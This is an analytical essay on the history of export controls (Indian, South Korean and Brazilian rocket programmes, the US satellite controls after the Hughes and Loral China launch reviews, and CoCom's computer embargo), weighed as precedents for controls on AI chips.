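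India had also missed earlier chances. In 1971 ISRO began a small engine project as a first step towards cryogenic engines, but closed it later that decade. In the mid-1970s the French company that licensed the Viking offered to add the HM-7 for one crore rupees, a thousandth of what it asked a decade later. ISRO declined on the grounds that it needed all its people for the Vikas and the PSLV. Frontline cites two former ISRO officials who find this decision hard to understand. The concern was reasonable, since ISRO had few liquid-engine specialists, and nobody could have known that the price would rise so much. But the 1992 sanctions could not have blocked an engine bought in the 1970s.

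India could still use communications satellites throughout this period. It paid foreign companies to launch those in the two-tonne class, so the main effects of the delay were the expense and India's dependence on those companies.

### South Korea buys a first stage

The United States limited South Korean rockets long before the MTCR existed. In the late 1970s South Korea accepted American missile technology and in return agreed to limit its own rockets, including space launchers, to a range of 180 kilometres with a payload of 500 kilograms. Wilson and Wood (2023), in *South Korea*, point out that such rockets could threaten Pyongyang but not reach orbit.

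In 2001 the two governments relaxed the agreement to allow civilian rockets of any range, and South Korea joined the MTCR. It had hoped membership would make foreign rocket technology easier to get, but the United States still had a policy of not helping other countries build new launchers. According to Moltz in *The KSLV I Launch and South Korea's Space Strategy*, talks with American suppliers failed because of high prices and US export controls unrelated to the MTCR.

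South Korea turned to Russia, and they signed an agreement in 2004. Russia would supply the large liquid-fuel first stage of the Naro-1 rocket and help build the launch site. South Korea would build the small solid-fuel second stage and the satellite. The first stage was in the MTCR's strictest category, but the guidelines allow such a sale between governments if the buyer promises to use the stage only for peaceful purposes and not to pass it on. *South Korea Attempts First Space Launch* (Crail) quotes Richard Speier, an American negotiator of the MTCR, who thought that a sale of hardware alone would barely meet the letter of the MTCR and would not meet its spirit.

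In 2006 Russia and South Korea signed a further agreement to safeguard the technology. The South Korean press reported that the United States had urged Russia to ask for the agreement. South Korean officials said the stage arrived ready-made, without the technology to produce it. Delays in the negotiations were one reason a launch planned for 2005 took place in 2009.

On the first flight of South Korea's rocket, in August 2009, the Russian first stage worked, but the cover around the satellite did not separate properly and the satellite burned up. The second rocket exploded about two minutes into its flight in June 2010, and South Korea and Russia blamed each other. The third reached orbit on 30 January 2013 with a satellite of about 100 kilograms. The programme had cost about 500 billion won, or roughly $450 million, and South Korea still couldn't build the first stage itself.

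### What the Korean engineers learned by watching

In *Heading Barehanded... The Pride of Domestic Technology Made by Our Hands*, an article in the newspaper Asia Economy, Kim quotes a former official who worked with the Russians. He said they showed Korean scientists their research facilities without properly explaining them, probably because they assumed the visitors would not understand what they saw. Kim describes the knowledge gained this way as no better than hearsay.

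People who had worked on aircraft gas turbines led the development of the turbopump, which forces fuel and oxygen into the engine at high pressure. The Korean team used American and Russian textbooks and looked at old rockets in museums. Kim reports in *Korean Researchers Searching Museum Achieve Success After 10 Years* that they sketched engines at the National Air and Space Museum in Washington, where old American engines were on public display although the United States was refusing to help South Korea build a launcher. The engineers couldn't learn from a museum engine how its makers had tested it or which designs they had rejected, and they found out some of this for themselves. Their pump exploded in its first test, in 2007, and took about five years to develop.

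In March 2010, before Naro-1 succeeded, South Korea began developing Nuri, a three-stage rocket that could carry 1.5 tonnes to low orbit. Its first stage used four engines, each with 75 tonnes of thrust. Fuel burned unevenly in the 75-tonne engine, a common and dangerous problem called combustion instability, so the engineers changed the design more than ten times. By the first launch, they had built 33 prototype engines and fired them 184 times, for a total of about five hours.

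Nuri first flew in October 2021, but its third-stage engine stopped too early for the dummy satellite to reach orbit. The second flight, in June 2022, succeeded. Development had taken 12 years and cost almost 2 trillion won, or about $1.6 billion.

The Korean accounts probably understate the Russian contribution. Newspapers wrote them around the time of the Nuri launches, when the public clearly wanted a story of national self-reliance. Russia helped build the launch site, and the Naro flights gave Korean crews practice in preparing and launching a large rocket. South Korea also tested its satellite cover on those flights. But the engines took the most work, and the Russians seem to have taught the Koreans little about them directly.

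Passing rocket technology on is expensive even within South Korea. Wilson and Wood report that transferring the Nuri rocket from the state research institute to private industry will cost between $500 million and $600 million from 2022 to 2027. That sum covers further launches as well as teaching.

### Brazil

Brazil has never reached orbit on its own rocket. It began flying small research rockets in the 1960s, and around 1980 its government approved a plan to launch a Brazilian satellite on a Brazilian rocket from Brazil by the end of the decade. The rocket, the VLS-1, had four solid-fuel stages. The air force ran the programme, and Brazilian companies were selling weapons to Iraq at the time, so foreign governments had some reason to worry about missiles. They refused Brazil guidance equipment and other parts, and the first launch slipped by years.

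Brazil tried to reassure the countries that had refused it rocket technology by creating a civilian space agency in 1994 and joining the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1995. Its satellite launcher, the VLS-1, then failed on its first two flights, in 1997 and 1999. On 22 August 2003, three days before the planned third launch, one of the rocket's motors ignited on the pad and the explosion killed 21 people, including many of the programme's most experienced engineers and technicians. The official inquiry criticised poor management and years of low funding.

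Brazil's government cancelled the VLS-1 rocket in 2016, a year after a plan to launch Ukrainian rockets from Brazil ended. In 2019 Brazil and the United States signed an agreement to protect American technology at the Alcântara launch site, which made it easier for foreign companies to use the site. A South Korean company flew a test rocket from there in 2023.

It's hard to tell how much the refusals contributed to Brazil's failure. They caused part of the early delay, which added to staff costs. But India also faced refusals and had several launch failures, and its government kept funding the work. Brazil's government funded its programme unevenly, and the programme lost much of its expertise in one accident. With foreign help, the VLS-1 might have flown before the money ran short, but that help could not have made up for weak political support.

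### Russia's new offer to India

Russia, which withdrew its technology from India in 1993, is now offering India a different engine, the RD-191. It burns kerosene with liquid oxygen and produces about 200 tonnes of thrust. Such engines are called semi-cryogenic because only the oxygen is very cold. Russia had already sold versions of the RD-191 abroad, according to Zak's *Angara's engine gets a job in the US*. One version powered South Korea's Naro-1, and an American company bought another for its Antares rocket under a 2014 deal.

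On 4 December 2025 Dmitry Bakanov, the head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, said that Russia and India had agreed on a joint engine programme (Interfax, *Russia, India to launch joint rocket engine program*, 2025). The next day Business Today's *Game-changer for ISRO* (2025) reported that Russia had agreed to transfer all the technology for the RD-191M, a newer version of the RD-191. That report seems to have been premature. The Moscow Times' *Roscosmos Exploring Rocket Engine Sales to India* (2025) describes talks about selling engines to India and producing them there, and notes that the two governments' joint statement mentioned no specific agreement.

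The talks have since moved forward. According to ISRO's annual report for 2025–26, as summarised in Republic World's *India-Russia Space Ties Deepen*, ISRO officials went to Moscow for technical discussions, and a draft contract for the engines was awaiting approval. The summary mentions the delivery of engines but not a transfer of the technology. In November 2026 Roscosmos was offering engines, technology and local production to foreign governments in general, according to *«Роскосмос» предложил зарубежным странам отечественные ракетные двигатели* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site.

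India is also developing an engine of the same kind, the SE-2000. The Week's *Russia may possibly fuel ISRO's semi‑cryogenic rocket engines* (March 2026) reported that the SE-2000 might not be ready for several more years and presented the Russian engine as a stopgap. The Week's *ISRO's semi-cryogenic engine is stronger, better* (2026) reported that in a test that June, the SE-2000's central machinery ran at a level equivalent to 175 tonnes of thrust, against a target of 200. India is in a much better position than it was in 1991, because if Russia withdraws again, India will lose some time but will still have an engine well advanced in testing.

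A full transfer of rocket technology from Russia to India would probably conflict with the Missile Technology Control Regime's ban on exporting factories, which applies even between members. Both countries are members, India since 2016, but Russia could still decide to go ahead. India would then have to learn how to use what it bought. Jagannathan (2026), in *Buy A Mature Rocket Or Design A New One?*, reports that a former ISRO chairman and other rocket experts warned that drawings, tools and training leave out much of the seller's tacit knowledge.

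### Why some countries persisted

Refusals can look less effective than they are because India and South Korea, which are well-known cases, succeeded anyway. Argentina and South Africa both worked on large rockets in the 1980s. Under American pressure, Argentina scrapped its Condor II missile in the early 1990s, and South Africa gave up its missiles and a planned satellite launcher. Both later joined the MTCR. Their new governments wanted good relations with the United States more than rockets, and they could buy launches for any satellites they built.

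The countries that continued had stronger reasons. India wanted to stop paying others to launch its satellites. South Korea was competing with North Korea, which tried to launch a satellite in 1998 and reached orbit seven weeks before Naro-1 did. North Korea had very little money and was under UN sanctions, but its government wanted long-range missiles badly enough to keep going after repeated failures. The MTCR seems to have had the most influence on governments that would accept an alternative.

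Refusals also lost much of their effect because another supplier was often willing to sell. France sold India the Viking engine, the Soviet Union offered it a cryogenic engine after Japan and the United States would not, and Russia sold South Korea a first stage. The United States narrowed the last two deals, but it had to offer Russia contracts worth several times the sale to change the Indian one. Russia was desperate for money in 1993 and wanted access to Western markets. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, it has lost most of its Western space customers, so the United States has much less to offer it for refusing another sale.

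## Did US satellite controls slow China or mainly hurt American manufacturers?

During the 1990s American companies shipped communications satellites to China and paid a Chinese state company to launch them. Some of the rockets failed, American engineers helped find out why, and in 1999 the United States moved satellites back under its arms-export rules, ITAR. European companies then began to advertise satellites without American parts. Many people in the American space industry concluded that the controls had sent business to foreign competitors without slowing China, and opponents of AI chip controls now make the same argument.

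### Why American satellites flew on Chinese rockets

In the 1980s the US government planned to launch nearly all satellites on the space shuttle, so American rocket makers cut production. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, satellite makers had too few rockets. American launch prices were also two to four times Russian and Chinese ones, according to *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a Stanford University critique of that committee. Some of the Asian companies that bought the satellites had Chinese investors and asked for a Chinese launch.

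The United States began regulating commercial satellites as military goods in 1976, according to *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner, 2020). It allowed American satellites to fly on European rockets in 1984 and on Chinese ones in 1988. In December 1988 the US and China signed an agreement that gave the Americans complete control over each satellite while it was in China. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress banned launches of American satellites on Chinese rockets unless the president declared each one to be in the national interest, which presidents did repeatedly.

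Chinese launches worried some American officials because the Long March rockets were developed from missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2003) explains that most of the rockets used the same booster as the DF-5, a missile that could reach the United States. Anything that made the rockets more reliable might therefore make the missiles more reliable too.

Satellite makers wanted the Commerce Department to handle their licences because it gave more weight to trade than the State Department did. Licensing moved to Commerce for some satellites in 1992 and for the rest in 1996 (Burris, 2010, *Tilting at windmills*, a law thesis).

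| Period | Department in charge of commercial satellites | Launches from China |
|---|---|---|
| 1976–1996 | State (Commerce for some from 1992) | Allowed case by case from 1988 |
| 1996–1999 | Commerce | Allowed case by case |
| 1999–2014 | State | Ended in practice |
| Since 2014 | Commerce for most | Banned |

The State Department kept control of rockets throughout, so an American company could have a licence to send a satellite to China and still break the law by telling Chinese engineers how to improve the rocket carrying it.

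### Apstar 2 and the fairing

On 21 December 1992, a Long March 2E rocket carrying Optus B2, an Australian satellite built by the American company Hughes, exploded 48 seconds after take-off. Hughes put 27 people on the investigation, and they spent more than 20 days meeting with Chinese engineers. They concluded that the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite on its way through the atmosphere, had collapsed and crushed the satellite.

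The fairing was part of the rocket, and Hughes's licence barred the company from giving any help that might improve the rocket. A House of Representatives select committee, chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox, later found that Hughes had discussed the fairing with the Chinese anyway. Hughes said that a Pentagon monitor had approved each disclosure. The monitor doubted this but could not fully remember, and nobody had kept complete records.

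The Chinese engineers did not accept that the fairing was at fault. They added some rivets to it but not the structural strengthening that Hughes had suggested. The next launch of a Hughes satellite on a Long March 2E succeeded in August 1994, but on 26 January 1995 another Long March 2E broke up about 50 seconds into its flight with Apstar 2, a Hughes satellite for an Asian company. Both accidents happened in winter, when high-altitude winds were strong, while the rocket's three successful flights took place in calmer air.

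This time Hughes went further and showed the Chinese charts of the fairing's weaknesses, including the rivets along its seam, the joint in its nose cap and its overall shape. Hughes had also found errors in the Chinese coupled loads analysis, a computer calculation of how forces pass between a rocket and its satellite during flight, so its engineers worked on the analysis with Chinese engineers in Beijing. A Commerce Department official approved the release of the charts, and later of the final report, because he assumed the fairing was part of the satellite. He did not consult the State or Defense Departments, and he later admitted that the approval was a mistake.

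Both sides had commercial reasons to be careful about blame. The Chinese feared that insurers would refuse to cover future launches, and Hughes wanted more Chinese business. Their joint statement of July 1995 gave two possible causes, one in the fairing and one in the connection between the satellite and the rocket. China then strengthened the fairing and Hughes changed the connection. The Long March 2E flew twice more in late 1995 and then went out of use.

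### Intelsat 708 and the insurers' review

On 15 February 1996 the first Long March 3B tipped over as it left the launch pad and flew into a hillside 22 seconds later, destroying a nearby village. Chinese officials reported six deaths, but other estimates reach about 100. The rocket was carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral.

Within two weeks the Chinese investigators traced the accident to the inertial measurement unit, the part of the guidance system that senses which way the rocket is pointing. They blamed a broken wire in the unit's inner frame. Another satellite, Apstar 1A, was due to fly on a similar rocket in July. In March an insurance broker told the Chinese that insurers would require an outside review of the findings before covering the launch.

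The Chinese launch company asked a Loral vice-president to lead the review. The committee included engineers from Loral, Hughes and the German company Daimler-Benz Aerospace, as well as retired experts from other Western organisations. They met Chinese engineers in California and then in Beijing, in April and early May 1996. The committee thought a broken wire in the inner frame did not explain all the data the rocket transmitted during its short flight. Their report suggested two other possible faults, one of them in another part of the unit, the follow-up frame, and recommended tests of all three.

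Loral had no licence for any of this. An employee faxed a draft to China on 7 May and the final version three days later. A Pentagon export analyst found out about it from the trade newspaper Space News, and the government ordered Loral and Hughes to stop. That autumn the Chinese announced that the fault was in the follow-up frame, where joints between gold and aluminium wiring had deteriorated.

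Several members of Congress blamed the looser Commerce Department rules for what had happened, but the dates make this doubtful for Intelsat 708. Loral had exported the satellite under State Department licences, and the full transfer to Commerce took effect only in October 1996, months after the review ended. The criticism fits the Apstar 2 case better, because a Commerce official had approved advice without the authority to do so.

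### How much did the advice help?

American agencies disagreed about the damage. In June 1996 the CIA judged that the Loral review had given China no significant missile technology. The Pentagon thought the review had very likely led the Chinese to the true fault, and in 1997 it added that the advice would probably make Chinese rockets and missiles more reliable. In 1998 a team from several agencies concluded that China might have found the fault sooner because of the review. The Select Committee adopted the more alarming view in its public report of May 1999, usually called the Cox Report. But the report also noted that, in the Hughes case, the agencies agreed any improvement would be in reliability, not in range or accuracy.

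Lewis Franklin, a retired intelligence expert and aerospace executive, wrote the chapter on rockets in the Stanford assessment. He agreed with the 1998 team that the review might have saved China some time. He doubted the Cox Report's suggestion that the guidance unit would be of much use in China's new road-mobile missile, because such a missile accelerates harder and has to survive being driven around. China's missiles in service also did not use fairings. Franklin had worked for TRW, a company in the space business, and sympathised with the satellite makers, but readers can check these engineering points.

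China's government replied in July 1999. The chapter *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts* claims that Chinese engineers found the fault entirely by themselves. It says that by the end of March 1996 they had already listed four possible faults, including the follow-up frame, and that on 9 April they decided to simulate that one. It also says that the outside committee held only four days of meetings and that the Chinese deliberately showed it only part of their work.

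The two accounts are closer than they sound, because the Cox Report accepts that the follow-up frame was on the Chinese list in March. It argues that the Chinese had ruled this fault out by the time of the Beijing meetings and reconsidered it only after the committee raised it. Documents the Chinese later gave Loral show that they began testing for it about ten days after receiving the final report. China's reply includes no documents from the time to support its earlier date. But a company trying to reassure insurers had good reason to present one settled explanation and keep its doubts private. Most likely, some Chinese engineers still suspected the follow-up frame and the outside report strengthened their case, though nobody can say whether this saved them weeks or months.

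Both sides have also cited China's later launch record. The Congressional Research Service counted 27 successful Chinese launches in a row from October 1996 to the end of 2002, which it said raised the question of whether American technology had contributed. The run was probably not just luck. According to China's reply, 6 of 57 Long March launches failed between 1970 and May 1999. If every launch had that chance of failing, 27 successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The failure rate before October 1996 was higher, because the 57 launches include the first part of the run, so at that earlier rate the run would be even less likely.

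But a real improvement could have had several causes. The Long March 2E, the rocket whose fairing Hughes had criticised, made none of the 27 flights, so Hughes's advice could have helped only if the Chinese applied it to other fairings. The guidance unit that the Loral committee reviewed flew on only three models of rocket. Another model then in use, the Long March 2C, had succeeded 14 times in a row before Hughes began its 1995 investigation. China also had its own strong reasons to improve after losing three foreign satellites in just over three years. Before the next Long March 3B flew, in August 1997, its makers announced 44 corrective measures. These covered all of the Loral committee's recommendations, but many were extra inspections and tests of the kind any rocket maker would introduce after such accidents.

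The Americans may have taught the Chinese more about how to investigate an accident than about any particular part. The 1998 team worried most about this, and Franklin thought the Chinese had seen a useful example of engineers refusing to accept an explanation that did not fit all the data. Knowing how to investigate is tacit knowledge. In *Satellites, Security, and Scandal*, Lamb (2005) quotes the State Department's position that a company can provide a controlled "defense service" even if it uses only public information. Lamb doubts the point of this rule, but it has a rationale, because an experienced engineer who picks out the relevant published method during an investigation supplies judgement that the publication does not contain.

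China did not need American engineers to build rockets. It had learned to do so with Soviet help in the 1950s and then largely alone. The insurers probably mattered as much as the engineers. They refused to cover launches until outsiders had checked the Chinese findings, which made the Chinese company more open about its failures. A European team could also have done that review.

### The return to ITAR

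In September 1998, before the Cox committee had finished its work, Congress added a section to the annual defence bill that returned control of satellite exports to the State Department. It held no committee hearings or floor debate on the change. President Clinton opposed the section but signed the bill in October, while the House was preparing to impeach him over an unrelated scandal. The transfer took effect on 15 March 1999, two months before the Cox Report became public.

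Loral settled with the State Department in 2002 for $20 million, of which $6 million went towards improving its own compliance. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003 on similar terms. Lockheed Martin, another satellite maker, had settled for $13 million in 2000. The Justice Department investigated but never brought criminal charges.

China was the reason for the change, but the new rules applied to everyone. Congress had exempted launches in allied countries, but the State Department read the exemption as covering only the requirement for Pentagon monitors, so a sale to France or Canada still needed an arms licence. Franklin expected the number of licences to rise from a few dozen a year to perhaps thousands. The rules also covered university research satellites, and Stanford withdrew from an international project to avoid registering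 as a munitions contractor.

Satellite trade with China more or less stopped. In 1997 a Chinese operator signed a $200 million contract with Loral for the Chinasat-8 satellite. Clinton approved the export in 1998, the State Department refused it in 1999, and the finished satellite was still on the ground in 2005.

### How badly did the rules hurt American companies?

The main evidence of harm comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which the Pentagon ordered and the Commerce Department helped to carry out. American companies' share of the world market for building satellites fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05. In a survey, about 200 space companies reported losing a total of $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of licensing problems, or nearly $600 million a year. Those losses equalled about 1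 per cent of the American space industry's total revenue, but 17 per cent of its foreign sales.

A follow-up study, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), estimated the losses for 2009 to 2012 at $988 million to $2 billion. About a quarter of the companies that responded said they had avoided exporting products covered by ITAR. A fifth said American rules had encouraged foreign companies to offer "ITAR-free" products.

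These estimates come from companies that wanted looser rules and had to guess what they would otherwise have sold. They may have counted orders they would have lost on price anyway. But they could not count customers who never asked for a quotation, so the true figure could be higher.

Hoffner shows that the fall in market share is weaker evidence of harm to American manufacturers than it looks. In 2013, with ITAR still in force, the American share was 69 per cent, higher than before the rules changed. Most studies that reported a decline used figures that ended before the recovery.

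The timing is also wrong, because the industry's statistics record a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, usually at least three years after the customer ordered it. Customers therefore ordered most of the satellites launched in 1996–98 in the early or mid-1990s, when the State Department still controlled many of them, so the 63 per cent does not measure how American companies did under looser rules. Most of the satellites launched in 2002 had also been ordered before the new rules could have had much effect. The first satellite sold as ITAR-free did not reach orbit until April 2005, at the end of the period of supposed decline.

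The telecommunications boom also collapsed in 2001, and two American satellite phone companies, Iridium and Globalstar, went bankrupt in those years. Lamb reports that customers around the world ordered only four commercial satellites in 2002. In such a small market, one or two orders can change a country's share a lot. The 69 per cent is also limited as evidence because it covers a single year. American companies might have done better still without the controls, but nobody has a good estimate of how much better.

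Companies that made parts probably suffered more than those that made whole satellites. *ITAR and the U.S. Space Industry* (2008), a report by the industry-backed Space Foundation, found that lower-level suppliers were hit hardest. This is plausible, because small companies can less easily afford export lawyers, and a European satellite maker that has tested and approved a European part has little reason to go back to the American one. Lamb cites a fall in the American share of the satellite components market from 90 per cent in 1995 to 56 per cent in 1999. But the new rules were in force for less than ten months of that period, and the Commerce Department was in charge for most of the rest. European suppliers were evidently catching up before Congress acted. Burris suggests several reasons why foreign space industries grew, including a wish for independence from the United States, national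 pride and profit.

### The satellite that was not ITAR-free

In 2002 the French company Alcatel Space began marketing satellites without American parts, and its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued to do so. Their main attraction was that customers could launch them cheaply from China. American officials who wanted to loosen the rules often cited these satellites. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, complained in 2010 that the European advertising was drawing away scientists and engineers as well as customers.

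The most successful model in Thales's ITAR-free line, the Spacebus 4000, turned out to contain American parts. Several American suppliers, including Aeroflex of New York, had sold components to Thales without the required licences. The State Department investigated, and Aeroflex paid a fine. By 2013 Thales had given up the ITAR-free line.

This counts against the claim that foreign companies could easily do without American suppliers. Europe had a large space industry and a commercial reason to design out American parts, yet a decade later its best-selling satellite model still contained them. But by then the satellites had launched, some of them from China, and the licensing system had not stopped them. The parts got through because their makers treated them as ordinary components, and officials found out only later.

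New rules published in May 2014 moved control of most commercial, scientific and civil satellites to the Commerce Department that November (SatNews, *Satellite Export Controls Now Fundamentally Changed*, 2014). Almost nothing changed for China, because Congress had agreed to the transfer on condition that no American satellite or component, however minor, could go there, even inside a foreign product. Hoffner thinks this condition did more to make the reform politically possible than the worry about ITAR-free satellites did. Because of the condition, the reform also did not test what would happen if the United States sold satellites to China again.

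### What China did without American satellites

China was already trying to build its own communications satellites in the 1990s. The head of its space technology academy said that its Dongfanghong satellites carried as much traffic as those from Hughes but were worse at navigating and keeping steady. He hoped to sell world-standard satellites by 2000, but that took longer. Sinosat-2, the first of a larger new type, failed in orbit soon after its launch in 2006 because its solar panels did not open. China's first communications satellite for a foreign customer, Nigeria, was launched in 2007 and lost power the following year. Later satellites worked, and China sold them to several developing countries.

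The ban probably both hindered and helped Chinese satellite manufacturers. Their engineers could not buy American components, which may well have contributed to the early failures. But Chinese operators could no longer buy American satellites either, so domestic manufacturers gained customers who might otherwise have gone to Loral or Hughes. For several years those customers could still buy from Europe, which weakened both effects. By the time the ITAR-free line ended, Chinese manufacturers were much better able to fill the orders.

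The ban had less to do with BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. China launched the first test satellite in 2000, a year after satellites returned to ITAR control, so the work must have started well before that change. China did not want its military to depend on American GPS in a war, and no American export policy would have removed that concern. BeiDou began worldwide service in 2020.

China's government approved its human spaceflight programme in 1992, when Chinese rockets were still launching American satellites. The programme's eventual goal was a space station. Since 2011 American law has largely prevented NASA from working with China, and China did not take part in the International Space Station. It finished its own station, Tiangong, in 2022. Exclusion may have made Chinese leaders more willing to pay for a separate station, but they had planned one for decades.

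The ban reduced China's commercial launch business. The Congressional Research Service found that China made no commercial launches between 2000 and late 2003, and most of the Western satellite market stayed closed to it because almost every Western satellite contained American parts. But government orders kept the Long March factories busy, and they mattered far more to the Chinese space programme than foreign orders did. Hoffner, who disputes that the controls ruined American industry, does not claim that they slowed China much. He leaves that question for further research and suggests that American companies may be losing the Chinese market unnecessarily.

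### Do satellites foretell the failure of chip controls?

James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, argues that export controls hurt American companies and strengthen their foreign competitors. In his account, the United States lost satellite sales when Europe subsidised its own component makers, while China continued with its Long March rockets. He says American software companies were also losing ground to foreign ones until the government relaxed its controls on encryption, the technology for scrambling data, in 1999. He also says that American refusals to sell drones to Turkey led it to build cheaper ones, which many observers think are better. He expects controls on chips to leave China with a stronger chip and AI industry.

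If Hoffner is right that American companies had a larger share of the satellite market in 2013 than in the 1990s, the controls did not permanently cost them their lead. Lewis's own account of encryption also suggests that a country can reverse this kind of harm, since he says that American companies became dominant after the rules changed. Reversible harm is a weaker objection to controls than the permanent loss of an industry, although some of the small component makers that Lewis mentions did leave the satellite business for good.

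The history of the Spacebus 4000 also suggests that foreign manufacturers may find American technology hard to avoid, and it is harder to avoid in advanced chips than in satellites. A customer refused an American satellite in 2002 could buy a good one from France, but customers refused American AI chips have far fewer alternatives, and the American rules also cover chips made abroad with American technology. Chip controls can still have an effect if some chips get through, because frontier training takes many thousands of them, whereas a country can get most of the benefit of communications satellites from a few dozen.

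Encryption seems the weakest of Lewis's comparisons because it is mathematics and software, which anyone can copy once published, and a foreign programmer could write a good version on an ordinary computer. Lewis allows that controls on military jet engines have had some success because they covered the know-how for making the parts as well as the parts. Making advanced chips also depends heavily on know-how, so by his own reasoning chips may be more like jet engines than encryption.

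None of this shows that chip controls will slow China. Hoffner's figures measure American sales, so they do little to challenge Lewis's other claim, that the satellite controls failed to hold China back. The United States has also applied its satellite controls more consistently than its chip controls. It has kept its satellite embargo on China for more than two decades, but in late 2025, three years after restricting AI chips, it decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a fairly advanced chip.

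## What did denying computers to rivals achieve?

Computers are a closer precedent for AI chips than satellites are. From 1949 the United States and its allies used CoCom, their joint export control committee, to keep advanced computers from the Soviet bloc. The United States later refused a supercomputer to India and supercomputer processors to China. All three went on to build their own computers, but the number and usefulness of these varied widely.

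### How the Soviet bloc copied IBM

Soviet computers of the 1960s were mostly built for scientific work. A program written for one model usually would not run on another, so users had to write much of their own software. IBM's System/360, released in the United States in 1964 and 1965, was a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Soviet planners decided to copy it under the name Ryad, and by 1969 they had persuaded Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland to join.

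The planners hoped that copying IBM's computers would save money and let them use IBM's large stock of programs, but copying was evidently expensive. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) reports that a senior Soviet academician put the cost of Ryad at 10 billion rubles. That was $13.8 billion at the official exchange rate, which overvalued the ruble, while IBM's original had cost about $5 billion.

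According to the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), Soviet-bloc engineers gained more from IBM's technical documents, some public and some confidential, than from the IBM machines they obtained. They could work out from the documents what each instruction had to do, but not how to make the parts in a Soviet factory. When they tried to copy a series of Texas Instruments chips exactly, they ran into production problems and had to alter the circuits. IBM's microcode, the lowest level of software, was almost useless to them because their components ran at different speeds from IBM's.

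Soviet designers used 12-layer circuit boards in the ES-1050, one of the larger models, while American designers typically used no more than four layers for a similar number of components. Western journals had praised many-layered boards, and the Soviet designers may not have noticed that American engineers lost enthusiasm when the boards proved hard to make. For long periods after installation, some ES-1050s barely worked. Adapting IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had taken to write them, partly because programmers can't easily learn from documents how to test a large system.

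The CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc was about seven years behind in general-purpose computers in the mid-1970s. It expected the gap to grow, so that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western ones of the early 1970s. A likely reason, given by the historian Chris Miller, is that by the time Soviet engineers had fully copied a Western plant, Western companies had moved on to newer technology.

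### What got through the embargo

CoCom's lists covered computers, software, telecommunications equipment, machine tools and, in the early years, even typewriters. Members could ask for exceptions, which ran into the thousands each year in the 1970s, when relations with Moscow were better. The United States itself approved exports of some System/360 machines to Eastern Europe, where Soviet engineers could inspect them.

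The Soviet Union also bought equipment for making computers. It paid about $2 million for several dozen machines that etch circuit boards, mostly from the United States, and reportedly bought two complete circuit-board plants from France. A lot of Western chipmaking equipment also reached Soviet factories, some of it illegally, but by 1973 the CIA knew of no complete chip plant that the Soviet Union had managed to buy. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, American and West German firms later helped it build its most advanced chip plant.

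The KGB set up a department for acquiring foreign technology in 1963, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents were working on this around the world. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that Soviet intelligence had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands, some of it by theft and some from open sources.

### The embargo or the Soviet economy?

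Soviet factories made about 1,300 digital computers in 1972, compared with about 3,000 in Japan and more than 20,000 in the United States. Soviet planners apparently hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 Ryads a year by 1975, but the CIA expected a few hundred. It compared the parts needed for 3,000 of the simplest Ryads with what Soviet factories were producing:

| Part | Needed for 3,000 Ryads | Estimated Soviet output, 1972 |
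|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits (chips) | 50–60 million | 30–40 million |
| Magnetic core memory | 6 billion bits | 2 billion bits |
| Magnetic disc units | 10,000 | Negligible |

The military had priority for many of the best chips. The CIA named the shortage of critical components as a main cause of the delay, and CoCom blocked chip plants more effectively than most other goods, so the embargo probably reduced the number of Ryads.

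But the programme also had problems that the embargo had not caused. It employed 300,000 people, while the entire American computer industry employed about 172,000. Ministries duplicated one another's research, and nobody had the authority to stop them. Most new programmers trained at universities, many of which had no computer. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, an article by Galeev and Sastry in the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes Soviet organisations bidding against each other for the same smuggled goods. A truck factory, several military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all try to get the same IBM computer.

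Soviet industry had struggled to use foreign technology well before Ryad. *Cooperation Across the Iron Curtain* (Autio-Sarasmo, 2010) uses Soviet archives to show that the government supplied about 2,000 imported machines, instruments and materials for study between 1955 and 1957, but inspectors found no breakthroughs. The study does not cover the military, which had the best engineers and shared little with civilian industry.

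East Germany is a rough comparison because it was under the same embargo. Its ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, and its circuit boards were close to Western quality. The difference suggests that manufacturing skill mattered a great deal. But the East Germans also had better access to Western technology through West Germany, which may explain part of their advantage.

Estimates of the embargo's effect differ. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, thought in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The Pentagon later calculated from a Soviet defector's documents that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. These figures are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things. Both sources also had a stake in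 the result, since Mountain had reason to show that his controls worked and the Pentagon of the 1980s that they needed tightening.

The two causes may be hard to separate fully. Cappiello (2010), in a thesis on computer controls in the 1960s, argues that Soviet policy changed in response to the controls and that both sides' policies widened the gap far more than anyone had expected. The decision to copy IBM fits this argument. It was reasonable for a country that could not buy computers freely, but it committed the whole bloc to following designs that were already several years old.

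### Three lessons for controls on China

Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno, political scientists at Dartmouth College, draw three lessons from CoCom in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. They expect lists of controlled goods to grow, targets to get hold of the goods anyway, and allies to quarrel over enforcement.

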